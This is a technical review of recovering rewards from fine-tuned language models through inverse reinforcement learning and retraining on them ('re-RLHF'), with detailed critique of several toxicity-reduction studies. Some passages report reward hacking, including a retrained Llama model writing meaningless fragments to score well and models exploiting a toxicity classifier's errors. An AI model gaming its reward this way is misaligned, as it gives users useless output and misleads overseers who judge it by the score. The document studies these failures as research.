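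A wrong reward scale does more damage with some training algorithms than with others. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) points out that two common methods discard the scale. GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares a group of outputs to the same prompt, usually divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DPO uses only which output in each pair won. Most re-RLHF studies use PPO, which keeps the scale when the KL penalty is inside the reward. With PPO of this kind and an unchanged $\beta$, the stretched scores that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered would therefore weaken the penalty relative to the reward.

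### What a Bradley-Terry reward converges to

Whether the scale comes out right depends on the loss used to fit the reward. Take two outputs to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$, one from the original model and one from the starting model, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ is the original model's is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)\,\pi_0(b)}{\pi^*(a)\,\pi_0(b)+\pi^*(b)\,\pi_0(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right).$$

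This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log ratio as the reward. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on tuning language models from verbal feedback, gives this derivation and checks it in a simulation with 100 million pairs and two policies over 100 actions, one shifted relative to the other. The fitted reward matched the log ratio.

A flexible enough reward, fitted to enough pairs, converges to the log ratio up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This doesn't require assuming that the original model behaves like a noisy human judge, because the pairs where it wrote the worse text occur at the rate the formula predicts.

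If the original model is at its optimum, the log ratio equals $r/\beta$ minus a constant. The fit therefore recovers the training reward already divided by $\beta$, so retraining should use a KL coefficient of 1, whatever coefficient the original run used. This conflicts with the usual instruction to keep every other setting the same. If the training rewards in the example had been 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with $\beta=0.1$, the original model would be the same and the fitted rewards would still be 0, 1 and 2. Retraining with the original run's coefficient of 0.1 would then put more than 99.9% of the probability on C. In the *RLVF* simulation, a coefficient of 1 likewise returned the preferred policy, and smaller ones exaggerated its difference from the other policy.

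Bou and colleagues' likelihood contains a fixed sharpness $\alpha$, so their reward should converge to the log ratio divided by $\alpha$. The matching coefficient is therefore $1/\alpha$.

The scale is less reliable with limited data. Long outputs almost never repeat, so the head must estimate each pair's probability from other pairs with similar features. If the features let the head order every training pair correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so the scale depends on the prior or on when training stops.

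### Why a margin loses the scale

A max-margin loss has no such target. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, repeats an older criticism that these methods treat the demonstration as clearly best and require it to score higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. The researcher chooses this margin, which is unrelated to $\beta$.

In the three-output example, suppose each output has its own free score and we minimise the average of $\max(0, M-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the original model's score minus the starting model's. With $M=0.8$, the margin that Patel and colleagues use, the best scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.6. They are the same with the doubled reward, which makes the original model's probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Retraining with a coefficient of 1 therefore gives probabilities of about 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46 in both cases, which is fairly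 close to the milder original model but far from the stronger one. A Bradley-Terry fit would have returned scores of 0, 1, 2 for the milder model and 0, 2, 4 for the stronger one.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of rewards, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the size of the differences, because smaller differences lead to more frequent reversals. Skalse and colleagues caution that the latter result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, since it requires the exact probability of each reversal.

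A margin-based reward can still work in re-RLHF if the researcher tunes the KL coefficient until the retrained model has moved as far from the starting model as the original did. That distance can then no longer be used to test whether retraining reproduced the original. Tuning the coefficient also corrects only the reward's overall scale, not the relative sizes of the reward gaps between outputs.

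### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

In the example, if we pair outputs from the original model with outputs from the starting model and score them with the exact training reward, the original model's output scores higher in about 57% of pairs and lower in 15%. In the other 28%, the two outputs are identical. Counting each tie as half correct gives a pairwise accuracy of 71%.

On average, no reward is better than the log ratio at identifying which model wrote which output, and in this example the training reward ranks outputs in the same order. The maximum accuracy depends on how much tuning changed the model. It is 84% for the original trained on the doubled reward, and would be close to 50% for a model that tuning barely changed.

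Bou and colleagues' accuracy of about 0.75 on Llama-3.2-1B is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because it could be close to the best achievable figure or well short of it. Someone with access to both models' probabilities could find out which by scoring the same pairs with the log ratio.

Accuracy can be high even when the dataset is less informative. If both models generate at temperature zero, as in Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, the original model always writes C and the starting model always writes A. Any reward that scores C above A is then 100% accurate. The data contain no information about B or the size of the gap between A and C.

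### Rewards for single tokens

So far each output has had a single score, but many methods assign a reward to each token. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) describes the usual framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and transitions are deterministic because each chosen token is added to the end of the text.

Splitting the reward this way adds a new ambiguity. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that the best policy stays the same when $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ is added to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called a potential, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. The paper also shows that no other kind of addition keeps the best policy the same in every environment.

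For text, with no discounting ($\gamma=1$), the added terms sum to $\Phi$ at the end of the output minus $\Phi$ at the prompt. By convention $\Phi$ is zero at the end, so the total change depends only on the prompt. Suppose $\Phi$ is 2 once the model has apologised, and 0 before that and at the end. The reward is then two points higher at the apology and two points lower at the end of the reply. Retraining on it should produce the same model as before, but someone who inspects the token rewards will find a bonus for apologising that was not part of the original training.

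Ng and colleagues also count multiplying the reward by a positive number as harmless. This holds in their setting, where the agent simply maximises reward, but with a KL penalty, rescaling the reward changes which policy is optimal. According to Skalse and colleagues, a policy that takes only optimal actions is compatible with a very wide class of rewards, while one that chooses softly, giving better actions more probability, determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. In text generation each action has only one possible result, so this does not change the reward for any text a model could write.

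Their theorem concerns policies trained with an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness) of known weight. It also applies to RLHF because a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_0$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write down every reward that fits a given soft policy. For any function $v$ of the state there is exactly one such reward:

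$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the entropy bonus, and $v$ is the value function, the total reward the policy can expect from each state onwards. The behaviour gives no information about $v$, because there are more rewards than independent probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each state has 50,000 token rewards, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so only 49,999 of them are independent. This leaves one number per state undetermined. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same relation to extract token rewards from language models they trained on demonstrations.

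Cao and colleagues show that observing the same reward under two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, would determine $v$ up to a constant. An auditor with one tuned language model has neither kind of observation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes another solution to van der Laan and colleagues, which requires knowing a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. An auditor could declare that the starting model is such a policy and so single out one reward, but that choice would rest on convention rather than evidence.

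Rewards are easier to identify for whole outputs than for single steps. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) proves that if transitions are deterministic and there is one starting state, soft-optimal behaviour identifies the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so this result agrees with the log-ratio formula. Identifying the reward of each step also requires the trajectories to overlap enough that one can solve for the step rewards from the totals. Text does not meet this condition, because every prefix is its own state and there are more prefixes than complete outputs.

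Randomness in the environment makes even the totals ambiguous. Kim and colleagues give the example of a world that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. One state could give ten points more reward than the others, and the agent would behave as if they all gave the same. A chatbot in a long conversation has a mild form of this problem because the user's replies are partly outside its control. Retraining with the same users should still return the same policy, because the parts of the reward that the behaviour could not reveal do not affect it, but retraining with different users may return a different one.

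### How well the formula predicts real training runs

All of this describes an exact optimum, and real training stops somewhere short of it. Hamidieh and colleagues offer the most direct test of whether the formula is still useful. They note that if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r=\sum_k\alpha_k r_k$, the formula makes the log ratios add up in the same way:

$$\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_0} = \sum_k\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0} + \text{constant}.$$

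Here $\pi_k$ is the model tuned on reward $r_k$ alone. We should therefore be able to predict the result of training on the combined reward by mixing the models' probabilities, with no further training. Hamidieh and colleagues tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on single rewards, mixed them, and compared each mixture with a model they had trained on the combined reward.

The table gives medians for mixtures that use the true weights. The error in reward gain is 0 if the mixture gains as much reward as the trained model, and 1 if it is as far off as the starting model. Relative KL is the mixture's KL divergence from the trained model divided by the starting model's KL divergence from the trained model.

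| Training method and rewards | Combined rewards | Error in reward gain | Same error for a second training run | Relative KL | Mixture closer than starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, simple text statistics | 32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, simple text statistics | 32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four general reward models | 8 | 0.08 | not reported | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
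| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.22 | not reported | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The formula does well for models trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate test on mathematics problems, where the combined reward traded off correct answers against length, the mixture came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single-reward model was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

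The second training runs are reference reruns, with exactly the right reward and only a new seed. The gain in reward still typically differed by 12% to 17% between runs. In setups like these, a retrained model that closes 85% of the gap may have done as well as a correct reward allows.

The scale problem also shows up in the data. The mixtures needed no adjustment with PPO, which keeps the scale, but with GRPO and DPO they fell short of the trained models, and Hamidieh and colleagues had to strengthen them by a factor computed from the log ratios.

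The mixtures in the DPO row matched the trained model's reward about as well as the GRPO ones did, but in most cases they were further from the trained model in KL divergence than the untouched starting model was. Measuring only the reward would miss this difference. DPO learns from a fixed set of texts, which may leave a model's behaviour outside those texts loosely determined.

These results support one consequence of the formula, that log ratios add up when rewards do, but they don't show that training reaches the optimum. If every run had stopped halfway to the optimum, all the log ratios would be half as large and would still add up. The GRPO runs were short, with only 28 training steps. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested larger models or longer training.

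### What the theory takes for granted

The guarantee assumes that retraining reaches its optimum, but real runs may fall short for reasons largely unrelated to where that optimum lies. It also assumes that retraining starts from the same model, $\pi_0$, because the optimum is found by multiplying that model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. A different $\pi_0$ therefore gives a different optimum.

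The data must be good enough to recover the reward with an error that is small relative to the KL coefficient $\beta$. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that if the recovered reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one on every output, apart from a prompt-only term, the KL divergence between the resulting optimum and the right one is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$. At $\beta=1$, an error of 0.1 allows a divergence of at most 0.005 nats, which is negligible. At $\beta=0.02$, which is closer to the small coefficients RLHF often uses, the same error allows up to 12.5 nats, and another bound in the paper lowers this only to 10.

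Recovered rewards are rarely accurate on every output. When the errors are small, the divergence is roughly their variance divided by $2\beta^2$, measured on text that the retrained model writes. A rare output that was missing from the samples used for extraction can dominate the divergence if the recovered reward scores it far too high and training makes it common.

The last assumption is that the original model is close to the optimum for its own training reward. Full optimisation on the log ratio returns the original model however badly it was trained, because the log ratio is always the reward for which that model is exactly optimal. The assumption matters for equating the recovered reward with the training reward, and also if both runs stop early. Suppose the original run covered half the distance to its optimum, so that its log ratio is $r/(2\beta)$ plus a constant. A retraining run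 that also covers half the distance to its own optimum ends at $r/(4\beta)$, halfway between the starting model and the original in log probability. A reference rerun on the training reward, stopped at the same point, would reach $r/(2\beta)$ and match the original.

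## Did retrained models match the original in the toxicity experiments?

The retrained models mostly came close to the originals on overall toxicity rates. Three studies retrained a language model on a reward recovered from a detoxified version of it, and in each study the better rewards brought toxicity down close to the level of the detoxified original. Joselowitz and colleagues reported the closest match, with a toxicity probability of 22.29% for their larger retrained model and 22.16% for the original. But the starting model was at 23.65%, so there was very little change to reproduce, and the recovered reward may reflect human toxicity labels more than the original model's behaviour.

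The three studies are not independent replications. The same five people, in a group centred at Imperial College London, wrote both the Patel and Bou papers, and all five had also worked on the Joselowitz paper.

### The models and the data

Joselowitz and colleagues started from two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF conversations. They then trained both models with PPO against a toxicity classifier, using a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic Jigsaw comments, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The smaller model trained for 600 steps with 16 outputs each and a KL coefficient of 0.035, and the larger one for 12,000 steps with 2 outputs each and a coefficient of 0.1. The retraining runs appear to use the same settings.

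The other two studies drew prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 99,000 text openings with toxicity scores from Perspective, an online scoring service. Both trained with the same reward, a public toxicity classifier built on the RoBERTa text encoder. Patel and colleagues kept only openings with a toxicity score above 0.3 for RLHF and above 0.5 for collecting pairs, and gathered 20,000 pairs per model. They recovered rewards from four small models but retrained only one, SmolLM2-360M. In a separate comparison of model sizes, their extraction had also worked best at 360 million parameters.

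In a 2026 ICLR paper, Bou and colleagues tuned models from Pythia-70M up to Llama-3.2-1B on continuations of about 20 tokens. Their RLHF had a much bigger effect than in the earlier study. The starting models wrote toxic continuations for roughly 12% to 26% of a fixed set of high-risk prompts, and after 80 to 100 epochs most of the tuned models were at 2% or below. Pythia-70M reached almost zero early on, but it also moved far from its starting model, and Bou and colleagues suspected it had moved too far. They checked samples by hand to make sure the text was still coherent.

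### How close the rates came

Joselowitz and colleagues report toxicity on two sets of prompts, over 15 seeds. Toxicity probability is roughly how often a model produces toxic text in response to RealToxicityPrompts, and the toxicity ratio is a similar measure for the Jigsaw comments. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| | 70M: toxicity probability | 70M: Jigsaw ratio | 410M: toxicity probability | 410M: Jigsaw ratio |
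|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.38% | 0.0559 | 23.65% | 0.0677 |
| Original model | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 0.0419 ± 0.0035 | 22.16% ± 1.16 | 0.0608 ± 0.0056 |
| Retrained model | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 0.0405 ± 0.0053 | 22.29% ± 0.55 | 0.0611 ± 0.0051 |
| Share of the gap closed | 110% | 110% | 91% | 96% |

The average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts gives similar shares, 115% and 94%. The Jigsaw ratio seems to come from the same comments that supplied the training prompts, so RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer test.

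At 70M, the retrained models reproduced the original reduction in toxicity well. RLHF had cut toxicity probability by 5.67 percentage points, about fifteen times the spread between original runs, so there was a clear effect to reproduce. The retrained models reduced it by a further 0.56 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that difference is about two standard errors, so it may be real, though it is small. The retrained models also varied nearly three times as much as the original ones.

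The 410M result is much weaker evidence, because RLHF had lowered toxicity probability by only 1.49 points and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.16 points. Even with the correct reward, a rerun would close only 22% of that gap if it came out one standard deviation worse than average, and 178% if it came out one better. Averaging over 15 seeds helps, but the estimated share of the gap closed still has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so a true share of 50% or 130% would be compatible with the data. Almost any reward that pushed the model slightly towards polite text could have produced a figure in that range.

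These calculations treat each seed as a fresh training run. If the team trained each model once and then sampled from it 15 times, the spread doesn't measure how much reruns differ. Either way, the seeds probably leave out variation from reward extraction, the least stable step. Identical extraction runs had produced rewards of very uneven accuracy, and the team retrained on rewards it had selected as good. The table therefore shows results for the best recovered rewards, and a typical one might do a good deal worse.

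Patel and colleagues compared two reward-extraction methods on the same starting model, SmolLM2-360M. After 100 epochs, the model gave toxic responses to about 4% of held-out prompts when trained with the training reward, 6% with a failure-aware reward and 9% with a standard IRL reward. How much of the training reward's reduction in toxicity the extracted rewards achieved depends on the model's starting rate. If that rate was 12%, the low end of the range in Bou and colleagues' experiments, the failure-aware reward achieved 75% of the reduction and the standard one 38%. If it was 26%, the top of that range, the shares were 91% and 77%.

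The paper does not report how many seeds were used for these three rates. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error on the difference between 6% and 9% would be about 1.2 points. With 100 prompts, it would be about 3.7 points, which is more than the difference itself. Variation between training runs would add to this error. Patel and colleagues also write that failure-aware rewards helped the model refuse requests more correctly, but they give no figures.

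Bou and colleagues retrained with the reward from each of the five rounds of their Bayesian procedure and plotted training curves with averages and standard deviations over five runs. With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as far as it did with the training reward. The average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model also changed similarly during training. With the round-1 reward, training became unstable and ended with higher toxicity.

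The toxicity curves are the main evidence on whether the retrained models match the original. The team trained with target-KL control, which steers a run towards a preset distance from the starting model, so two runs with the same target should end up at similar distances whatever their rewards are. Two models can also be equally far from the starting model in different directions. The reward curves are hard to compare because the recovered reward and the training reward have different scales. If each curve shows the reward that its own run was maximising, the resemblance means that both runs improved and then levelled off.

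The toxicity comparison is less informative when rates are very low. If the correct reward lowers a model's toxicity to around 2%, any reward that penalises toxicity strongly enough will produce a similar rate. The comparison is also less informative for Joselowitz and colleagues' 410M model, because the original RLHF had hardly changed its toxicity. Among the results with printed numbers, a bad reward could most easily have produced a different toxicity rate in their 70M model and Patel and colleagues' SmolLM2.

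### When the original tuning had failed

Joselowitz and colleagues also recovered rewards from models whose RLHF had gone badly, and retrained models on those rewards. The smaller retrained model had a toxicity probability of 16.51% (± 3.24) and the larger one 23.60% (± 0.46). The team considers both results bad and thinks they show how much RLHF depends on a good reward.

Re-RLHF is supposed to reproduce the original model, and here the original tuning failed to reduce toxicity. The paper's plots show almost no change in toxicity between texts from before and after that tuning, and most individual texts received nearly the same score both times. A faithful copy should therefore be about as toxic as the starting model, even though that is a bad outcome for a developer who wants a less toxic one. At 410M, the retrained model's toxicity was 23.60%, compared with 23.65% for the starting model.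 If the failed original also stayed near 23.65%, the retrained model matched it at least as closely as in the successful run.

The 70M model is a real failure by the same standard. Retraining raised its toxicity rate by about four points from a starting rate of 12.38%, an increase of nearly five standard errors over 15 seeds. The original model had also failed, but its toxicity had barely changed, so the recovered reward caused an increase that the original training had not.

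The reward's scores suggest how this could happen. They were all near 425, and the differences of a few points between comments were unrelated to toxicity. With a KL coefficient of 0.035, a one-point difference would multiply the odds between two outputs by more than a trillion at the theoretical optimum. Real training stops far short of that, and the software may have rescaled the rewards or adjusted the coefficient along the way, but a reward that is mostly noise can still change a model substantially.

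The 410M reward was also odd, though apparently less harmful. It caught 18% of toxic comments in the test set, and its scores clustered near +200 or −200. So it penalised some toxic text heavily, which may be why the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.255 to 0.236 even though its toxicity probability hardly changed.

No method could recover the toxicity reward used in the failed run from the model's outputs alone. That would be a more ambitious goal than matching the original model, since retraining with that reward would have produced a politer one. If tuning barely changed the model's probabilities, the log ratio between the model before and after tuning is close to zero for every output. The outputs would then look the same whether the reward had been for politeness or for anything else the model had failed to learn.

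### Whether the rewards came from the models' behaviour

A match is evidence of recovery only if the reward was learned from the original model's outputs. In their main text, Joselowitz and colleagues describe learning it from pairs of model outputs, but in their training details they describe using labelled Jigsaw sentences. Several other details in the published version suggest that they used the labelled sentences.

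In the error analysis of the recovered 410M reward, the training set contains exactly 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic comments. Such an even split would be unlikely among model outputs but normal in a balanced sample of labelled comments. The reward classified 698 of the toxic comments and 549 of the non-toxic ones correctly, so it matched the human labels 83% of the time, but it matched the training reward only 73% of the time. A reward recovered from the original model's behaviour should normally be closer to the reward used to train that model than to human labels the model never received. The recovered rewards also predicted the human labels slightly better than the training reward did, which would be more surprising if they were copies of the training reward than if they were classifiers trained on the labels.

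The failed RLHF runs suggest that the scoring head did not learn from the same labelled comments whatever model was under study. If it had, a failed run should have made little difference to the reward, but the rewards from those runs were nearly useless. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute this to data that mixed toxic and non-toxic text, which fits model outputs better than labelled comments. They also write that they wanted a reward "for perfect demonstrations". Perhaps they used labelled comments as examples of ideal behaviour in the successful condition and actual model outputs in the failed one. The comparison of good and poor RLHF would then really compare human labels with model outputs. This is only a guess, because the error analysis seems to list the same comments as training data in both conditions.

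Even the method described in the main text may involve toxicity labels. The text describes the original model's outputs as non-toxic and the starting model's as toxic. Outputs wouldn't divide that cleanly between the two models, so someone may have filtered the pairs by toxicity before fitting the reward.

If the labels explain the match, the experiment shows only that two models trained with different toxicity classifiers ended up about equally toxic, not that the original reward was recovered. This would be useful for building a detoxified model, but an auditor couldn't use it to discover an unknown reward.

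Joselowitz and colleagues also ran a small demonstration in which the source of the data is clearer. They trained Pythia-70M to complete sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}" with either toxic or non-toxic adjectives. Before RLHF, its 500 completions contained 151 known toxic adjectives, 217 known non-toxic ones and 132 words on neither list. After RLHF, they contained no known toxic adjectives, 499 non-toxic ones and one unlisted word, and the number of distinct non-toxic adjectives had fallen from 50 to 31. The team fitted a reward to the non-toxic outputs of the tuned model and the toxic outputs of the earlier one. This reward separated the two kinds of adjective with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Selecting outputs this way still requires knowing which adjectives are toxic, and the team did not retrain a model with the fitted reward.

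In this demonstration, precision was still 0.64 with no toxic examples, and it rose to 0.74 as the researchers added them. When they kept the toxic examples fixed and added non-toxic ones, precision fell. A few toxic examples, which show the behavior that tuning removed, seem to be more useful than many non-toxic ones.

Patel and colleagues may also have used labels in their retraining experiment. Their method can flag difficult examples using either toxicity labels or the score differences between paired outputs, and they don't report which version trained the 6% model. In the abstract, they promise results "without requiring external classifiers or supervision", which suggests score differences. They also used the version without labels in their one detailed comparison of failure-aware and standard IRL, where it correctly classified 82.5% of 10,000 Jigsaw comments, against 77.0% for standard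 IRL. But if labels helped to train the reward used for retraining, some of its advantage over standard IRL came from information that an auditor with only the two models' outputs would not have.

Bou and colleagues' retraining result is the best evidence of the three that a reward learned from behaviour can detoxify a new model, because their labels record only which model wrote each text.

### Reward scores that failed to predict the result

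In these experiments, the standard checks on a reward often disagree with each other or miss the important failure, so they don't reliably predict how retraining turns out. Reliable checks would be useful because checking a reward takes much less compute than retraining on it.

In Patel and colleagues' tests on Pythia-410M, the two failure-aware versions that flag examples by score differences had the best F1 scores for classifying toxic text, 0.770 and 0.802. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts a classifier catches with the share of its toxic labels that are correct.) The standard methods scored 0.747 and 0.760. But the same two failure-aware versions had by far the largest STARC distances from the training reward. As a rough guide, if all the scores were normally distributed, the distances would correspond to correlations with the training reward of about 0.65 for those two versions and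 0.75 for the standard methods.

The paper's text wrongly states that the version without labels has the lowest STARC error and reduces it by up to 24% compared with the baselines. The 24% change in the table, from 0.686 to 0.850, is an increase. The largest reduction is 11%, from a version that uses toxicity labels.

Part of the confusion may come from the paper's two definitions of STARC. The main text defines it as a distance between scores after removing differences in shift and scale. An appendix defines it as the average squared error that remains after fitting the training reward to the recovered one. With the appendix formula, multiplying a recovered reward by ten would increase its distance a hundredfold without changing any rankings. Failure-aware IRL requires wider score gaps on difficult pairs, so it could get a worse figure just by producing larger scores. If the team computed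 the table with the main text's formula, scale can't explain the worse figures, and the two versions do resemble the training reward less.

How to interpret the retraining result depends on whether the 6% model's reward used labels. If it was trained on a reward without labels, the method that was further from the training reward on Pythia-410M produced the less toxic model on SmolLM2-360M, and an auditor relying on STARC would have chosen the wrong reward. If the reward used labels, the STARC distances and toxicity results agree, because the versions with labels had the smallest distances. The published figures fit either account, since the team measured STARC on one model and retrained another.

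Bou and colleagues found that their round-1 reward caused reward hacking. By epoch 100, Llama-3.2-1B continued a long, angry prompt about writers who profit from other people's pain with "Edit. And", and another prompt with "Mcument?)". These fragments contain no insults, but they are not an improvement because they make no sense. The model wrote fluent sentences again with the round-2 reward and in later rounds.

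Pairwise accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it was nearly the same after one round as after five. If the single-round reward in that comparison is the one that caused the hacking, the worse reward even had slightly higher accuracy. The AUC for single texts was higher for the later reward, but few people would infer from the earlier reward's 0.795 that the retrained model could no longer finish a sentence. This result is the best argument in the three studies for actually running the retraining.

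Bou and colleagues conclude that the posterior has to narrow before the reward is safe to train on. But retraining uses only the average weights, and these could have improved just because the procedure had used twice as many pairs and run for twice as many steps by the end of round 2.

The round-1 reward ignored the prompt, but that doesn't explain the fragments either, because the training reward also ignored it and produced coherent models. The round-1 reward must have favoured fragments, perhaps because 20-token continuations often end abruptly and the features reflected some accidental difference between the two models.

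The reported calibration doesn't help explain the difference. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.053 for both rewards. But each pair in the wrong order has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the five-round reward, which gets 24.8% of pairs wrong, should have a Brier score of at least 0.062. The accuracy and the Brier score must come from different pairs, or the team must have adjusted the probabilities between the two calculations.

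Joselowitz and colleagues' 70M reward looked poor by one standard check but trained a model well. It identified only 50% of the toxic comments in the test set, although it passed 99.2% of the non-toxic ones. Those rates average to 75%, well below the 84% accuracy that the team reports elsewhere for its good 70M reward. But the check used a score of zero as the cut-off between toxic and non-toxic, and the zero point is irrelevant in RLHF. The reward still scored non-toxic comments ten points higher on average (11.1 versus 1.1).

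Some of the recovered reward's errors are more serious because they concern differences between similar texts. The team removed the insult from the end of an angry request to stop editing a Wikipedia page. The training reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The recovered 70M reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39, so training a model on it would do almost nothing to discourage the insult. The 410M reward rose clearly, from −8.74 to −2.27, but its score still counted the version without the insult as toxic.

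So a retrained model can match the original's toxicity rate even if its reward fails to penalize an obvious insult. Small models often produce cruder toxicity, and a reward that mainly penalizes swearing may be enough to suppress most of it. But an auditor who read that reward as a description of the original model's incentives would wrongly conclude that nobody had trained the original to avoid insults.

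### One behaviour, measured as an average

Bou and colleagues also tried their method on helpfulness, using a public helpfulness reward model as the training reward. The recovered rewards ranked the original model's answer first in 72.5% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUC for single texts was 0.70 for both models, compared with 0.83 and 0.92 on toxicity. These figures measure only the recovered rewards. The team limits its claims about retraining to the toxicity task, and reports no retrained model for helpfulness and no retrained 8B model for either task.

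Toxicity is therefore the only behaviour in the three studies with a retraining result, and it is an unusually easy case. A classifier can often recognise a toxic reply from a few words without knowing the question. A reward for helpfulness has to account for the prompt, whether the answer is correct and how much detail the person wanted, and a 20-token continuation has little room for any of these.

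The toxicity rates in the studies by Patel and colleagues and Bou and colleagues probably come from the same RoBERTa classifier that served as the training reward. A model trained directly on that classifier can learn to exploit its mistakes, while a model trained on a recovered reward never receives the classifier's scores. Part of the difference between 4% and 6% in Patel and colleagues' experiment could therefore reflect this exploitation, and a human reader might find the two models equally polite. Both models might also avoid the words that the classifier detects but remain rude in ways that it misses.

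All three studies compare average toxicity rates, which can match even when the models behave quite differently. Two models that are each toxic on 60 out of 1,000 prompts both have a rate of 6%, whether they fail on the same 60 prompts or have none in common. A retrained model that insults different people, or responds badly to different subjects, has not reproduced the original in the sense an auditor cares about.

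The published samples don't show whether the retrained models matched the original. For rounds 1 and 2, Bou and colleagues print the retrained model's text beside the starting model's. One prompt describes a project that aims to "get back at" men. The starting model repeated the prompt's insults, while the model retrained on the round-2 reward turned the project into a charity that helps girls in India find work. This is certainly less toxic, but without the original model's continuation we can't tell whether the original had learned to change the subject in the same way.

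Anyone could easily make part of this comparison. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the user jaredjoss has posted *pythia-70m-irl-29eps-01-rlhf-model* and *pythia-410m-irl-6eps-15reps-rlhf-model*, whose names suggest that they are retrained models from the Joselowitz project. A reader could compare each one's replies with those of an original model of the same size on the same prompts.

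## Do the models match when compared directly, and on other tasks?

In the most direct comparison so far, the retrained models nearly match the originals in average quality but may still behave quite differently. Beigi and colleagues made this comparison as part of IR³, a method for finding and repairing reward hacking. They used five general reward models for helpfulness and safety as training rewards, rather than a toxicity classifier. Retraining closed about 94% of the gap in training reward but removed only about half of the KL divergence from the original model, although some of the paper's KL figures conflict.

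### Picking one reply out of five

For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues sample one reply from the original model and four from the starting model. A reward network scores all five, and training adjusts it until the original model's reply stands out. The network's probability that reply $i$ came from the original model is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct reply. With one starting-model reply instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Beigi and colleagues call the method contrastive IRL, and prove that it determines the reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. With enough data it therefore converges to the same log ratio as a Bradley-Terry fit.

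This reward depends on the prompt as well as the reply, unlike the rewards in Bou and Patel's studies. Its network has 98 million parameters, making it much larger than a linear head, and trains on 50,000 contrastive examples. With only 5,000 examples, its rank correlation with the training reward fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

The starting model was a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Across the five training rewards, the recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and ordered 84% to 88% of reply pairs the same way. The top 10% of replies under each recovered reward overlapped by 89% to 93% with the top 10% under the original. The team checked these replies separately because training moves a model towards them.

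### The retrained models' scores

For forward verification, Beigi and colleagues trained the starting model on each recovered reward, using the same PPO settings as the original run.

| Training reward | Win rate against original | Shortfall in training reward | KL from original | GSM8K, retrained / original | MMLU, retrained / original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 49.2% ± 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.021 | 43.1 / 43.2 | 54.2 / 54.3 |
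| HelpSteer2 | 48.9% ± 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 42.8 / 43.0 | 54.0 / 54.2 |
| RM-HH | 48.5% ± 2.2 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 42.5 / 42.8 | 53.8 / 54.1 |
| RM-Safe | 47.8% ± 2.3 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 42.0 / 42.4 | 53.5 / 53.9 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 45.8% ± 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.034 | 41.5 / 42.1 | 53.2 / 53.8 |

The shortfall is the original model's average training reward minus the retrained model's. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the two models' replies to the same prompts. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

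Four of the five retrained models have win rates against their originals that are statistically compatible with 50%, and only the ArmoRM model clearly loses. But every retrained model is slightly worse than its original on reward, win rate and both benchmarks. Chance differences between runs should go in both directions, so the recovered rewards probably miss a little of what the training rewards contained.

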